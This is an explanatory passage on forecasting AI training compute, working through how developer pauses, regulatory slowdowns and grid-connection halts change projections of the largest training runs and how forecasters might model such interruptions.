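The trend in AI can break without any shortage of chips or power. *AI in 2030* lists tight regulation, a loss of investor confidence, an economic downturn and war as possible causes. Developers can also choose to stop training. In 2026, OpenAI paused some of its training over safety concerns, in one case for two weeks.

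Short pauses have little effect on long-range projections. If training compute grows 4.2x a year, a two-week pause makes the largest run on any later date about 5% smaller than it would otherwise have been. A six-month pause halves it. Developers may partly catch up, because new chips keep arriving while training is paused. A rule that slows growth can reduce the size of the largest run more than a temporary stop. Lowering growth from 4.2x to 3x a year roughly halves the largest run after two years, as a six-month pause would, and the gap keeps widening.

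A halt to grid connections works differently because it affects data centres that would have opened years later. Suppose a state with a tenth of the AI capacity planned for 2030 stops approving connections, and companies can't build elsewhere or generate their own power. If power is the tightest limit, the national ceiling falls by 10%. If compute grows 4.2x a year, it would reach the lower ceiling less than a month earlier than it would have reached the original one. The halt could still delay a particular company for years if its largest site was in that state. Someone counting planned power capacity would see the effect immediately, but the trend in training compute wouldn't change until the missing data centres were due to open.

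Forecasters can include such events as an explicit risk. If a year-long halt to all large training runs has a 5% chance of starting each year, the chance of at least one halt within five years is 23%. Including this risk hardly changes the median date, but it makes the late end of the range about a year later. The 5% would be a judgement about politics that can't be derived from training data or an inventory of power plants.

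If forecasters treat the months of a pause in training as normal data, a temporary stop looks like a lasting slowdown in the growth rate. A pause can also look the same as secrecy, since in both cases no large new model appears in the database. With records of when a developer stopped and restarted training, forecasters could remove the interruption before fitting the trend.
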